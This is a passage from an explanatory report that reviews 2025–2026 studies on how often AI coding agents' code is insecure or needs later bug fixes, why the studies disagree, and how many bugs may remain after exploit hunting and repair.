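| AutoBaxBench, hard | 83% | 25% | 70% |
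| AutoBaxBench, all | 83% | 36% | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For AutoBaxBench as a whole, it is (83 − 36) ÷ 83, or about 57%. Harder applications worked about as often as easier ones but had flaws more often, so passing ordinary tests was weak evidence that an application was secure.

The measured number of flaws also depended on the attacks used. When von Arx and colleagues ran their own attacks on programs written for the original BaxBench, they counted more than twice as many insecure programs as the experts' attacks had found. They attribute much of the difference to using more methods and looking for more types of flaw. But they also missed 164 programs that the experts' attacks had broken, mostly because the new attacks didn't check whether passwords were stored as plain text.

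The newest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, so these results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The models also wrote most of the programs each from a single request. Letting them work as agents improved the scores slightly, but there were still fewer secure programs than working ones.

The results are relevant to an online game with accounts and a shared ranking, like EggGame, whose server let anyone read all the players' records, but they have little relevance to a single-player offline card game.

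### What happens after projects accept the code

Other researchers follow accepted changes to find out how many later need fixing. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked at changes that five coding agents made to popular open-source projects. For each change, they searched the next 30 days for a bug fix that edited at least one of the same files. Human reviewers and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the fix corrected something the original change had introduced.

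Of 4,505 agent changes, 22.9% had a later bug fix in the same file, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the change itself. Counting every fix in the same file would have overstated the rate about fivefold.

To compare agents with people, the researchers used a shorter period that covered both groups. In that period, 3.68% of agent changes and 2.34% of human changes needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The true rates are probably higher for both groups, because the method misses fixes that came more than 30 days after the change, edited only other files or were part of a larger change.

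In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) reached a similar result by following individual lines of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. The rate of corrections of all kinds, including security fixes and reversals, was 49% higher for agents' code (confidence interval 5% to 112%). A line that a bug fix changed wasn't necessarily wrong, since a programmer may rewrite ten lines to correct one.

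Counting all changes together, Xia and Miller found no clear difference in how soon lines changed. Agents' lines had more bug fixes but less tidying and fewer changes for new releases. A developer who looked only at how much code survived would have missed the extra bug fixes.

Agents' lines needed later changes more often, relative to human lines, in projects that accepted more changes without review. The relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes. This is a correlation, and the six project characteristics the researchers examined explained only about 6% of the variation between projects. Still, it is a reason to be careful about applying these rates to vibe-coded software, which may not be reviewed at all.

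Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, within a project, a change that took ten times as many commits (saved steps) had about six times the odds of needing a fix later, even after accounting for the number of files. An exploit hunter with access to an agent's work history could therefore start with the features that took the most commits.

### Why other studies disagree

Some studies report results more favorable to agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 accepted agent changes with the same number of human changes from the same projects and periods, and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs less often. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that human bug fixes followed AI-written commits less often than expected.

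Part of the explanation may be that agents get easier work. The comparison of 2,275 pairs found that developers mostly use agents for repetitive and well-defined jobs, such as updating dependencies and writing documentation or tests. An agent that corrects spelling in a manual will rarely introduce a bug. Pairing changes from the same project and period doesn't make the tasks equally hard.

Counting only human bug fixes can also make agents look better than they are. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the fixes to agents' faulty changes came from the same agent that made the change. A study that ignored those fixes would miss most of the agents' known mistakes.

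Researchers can't always tell which code is AI-written, either. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but looking only for its official account would have found just 3.3% of them. AI-written code that nobody recognises ends up in the human group, which tends to make the two groups look more alike. The methods also pick up different agents. Claude Code leaves many commits but few formal change requests, and it accounts for only 63 of the 4,505 agent changes in *Who Finishes the Job?*

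The choice of statistical method can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used 88 analyses to measure how long 854,139 lines of code lasted before somebody changed them. Lines by the agent Devin changed sooner than human lines in 15 of 22 analyses when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only three when the researchers allowed for lines in the same project often changing together.

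To see why, suppose one programmer replaces an entire 500-line file. If every line counts separately, a single decision looks like 500 failures.

Rahman and colleagues also tried Xia and Miller's method on their own data. Whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each later change. Labels from simple keyword rules often differed from human judgements, while language models' labels matched people's about as well as two people's labels matched each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their labels closely matched one researcher's on a sample of 100. Xia and Miller's finding could therefore be correct for their projects without applying everywhere.

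| Study | What it counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Changes that needed a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that a bug fix changed within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Xia and Miller | Serious security warnings per line, relative to people | 1.51 | 1 |
| *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* | All static analysis alerts per thousand lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |

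The first two rows are the best evidence here on bugs that mattered to someone, because in both cases a developer made a fix. The other two depend on which patterns a tool recognises. An average for all agents may also hide large differences between them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differed more from one another than from people.

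Companies' figures suggest agents do worse, but these are weaker evidence. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, sampled 470 changes and reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written changes as in human ones. Its own tool found the issues, and the total includes readability problems, such as badly named variables, as well as crashes. The figure is close to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' 1.62, but they counted fixes to faulty changes, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

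Faros AI sells software for tracking engineering teams, and its figures come from its own customers. Companies that pay for such tracking may not be typical, and teams that adopt AI quickly may also differ from other teams in many ways.

### Finding a bug doesn't remove it

A bug is gone only when somebody fixes it without creating another. If a game starts with *N* bugs,

residual bugs = *N* − bugs properly fixed + bugs that the fixes introduce

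Suppose exploit hunters find 40 of the card game's 60 bugs. If the agent properly fixes 32 of them and introduces four new bugs, 60 − 32 + 4 = 32 bugs remain. The finished game still has more than half as many bugs as it started with, even though the hunters found two thirds of the original ones.

A repair can also pass the visible tests but leave the security flaw in place, which *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) calls a "fake fix". In the card shop, an agent might stop the map from switching the removal button back on and add a test for that. The test would pass, but opening the deck list could still switch the button back on.

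Biolo and colleagues detect fake fixes by running hidden tests that try other ways to exploit the same flaw. In a pilot, eight doctoral students produced 16 repairs by hand and 16 with GPT-4o mini. Two of the manual repairs were fake fixes, and none of the AI-assisted ones were. The sample is far too small to show that AI help is safer, and the model was old. Hidden tests would suit exploit hunting well, because the hunter could report one version of an exploit and keep a second to check the repair.

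Bug fixes by AI agents can introduce new problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used static analysis to compare Python code before and after 1,210 accepted bug fixes by agents. Most of the new issues were awkward code that would be harder to maintain. New bugs were less common but often severe. Some agents seemed to introduce more issues than others, but the size of their changes accounted for most of the difference. A developer can reduce the risk by asking for the smallest change that fixes the bug.

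Agents also correct some mistakes before anyone else could see them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the working records of an entirely AI-written program. On 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude wrote code, it made an error and corrected it before saving the work to the project's history. Four of these errors were in the program itself, eight were in new tests, and three were failures to update the tests after a correct change. So when a test failed because of an error, the test was usually at fault, and changing the program to satisfy it could have added a bug. This is one project, but these errors don't appear at all in studies that start from saved changes.

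Finding bugs can easily outpace fixing them when other people have to make the repairs. Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to Anthropic's models to find flaws in existing software. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed in early November, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers, or about one fix for every 23 reports.

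The ledger probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the count of fixes also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

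Even so, the ledger gained 4,613 published findings and only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2. Checking is also slow. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

These numbers don't measure the bug rate of AI-written code, because the project searches existing software regardless of who wrote it. The developer of a small AI-written game is also in a different position from a volunteer maintainer, because an agent can attempt a repair within minutes. The main risk for that developer is that the agent makes a bad fix and nobody checks it.

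### What the evidence allows for current models

None of the studies above counted the bugs left in AI-written software after exploit hunters had tested it and somebody had fixed the bugs they found. The studies of accepted changes describe code after ordinary tests and, in some projects, a review. The security benchmarks include attacks on programs, but no repairs followed by a second round of attacks. Any figure for the remaining bugs is therefore a guess based on the starting number of bugs, the share that hunters find and the quality of the fixes.

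The starting number alone is very uncertain. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 4.5% of agent changes needed a verified fix within a month. If a game consists of 100 similar changes, and each has an independent 4.5% chance of needing a fix, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.955^100 ≈ 99%

with four or five such changes on average. If current models are nine times as reliable, the rate falls to 0.5% per change, and the chance is still about 39%. A hundred changes to one game aren't really independent, because later features depend on earlier ones. The calculation also includes only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed quickly.

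The number could be much higher, based on METR's study. If maintainers would reject half of the changes that pass automated tests, up to 50 of the 100 could be flawed, although many of the flaws would be matters of style. For a game of this size, the evidence is consistent with anywhere from zero to several dozen faulty changes. A figure near either end would need strong support from tests of the actual game.

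Results for whole games also vary widely. About 19% of described features were faulty in Jia and colleagues' experiment, while 0.9% of checked game events didn't work properly for Claude Opus 5 in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. The second figure excludes missing features, and the studies used different games, models and marking, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

It is also unclear whether current agents write more or fewer bugs than people. The studies that traced fixes most directly found bug rates about 1.5 to 1.6 times as high for agents, but others found lower rates for agents, and all this evidence predates the models of late 2026. Better models should make fewer mistakes on the same task, but developers also give them larger tasks and read less of the code, so more bugs could reach users even as the rate per change falls.
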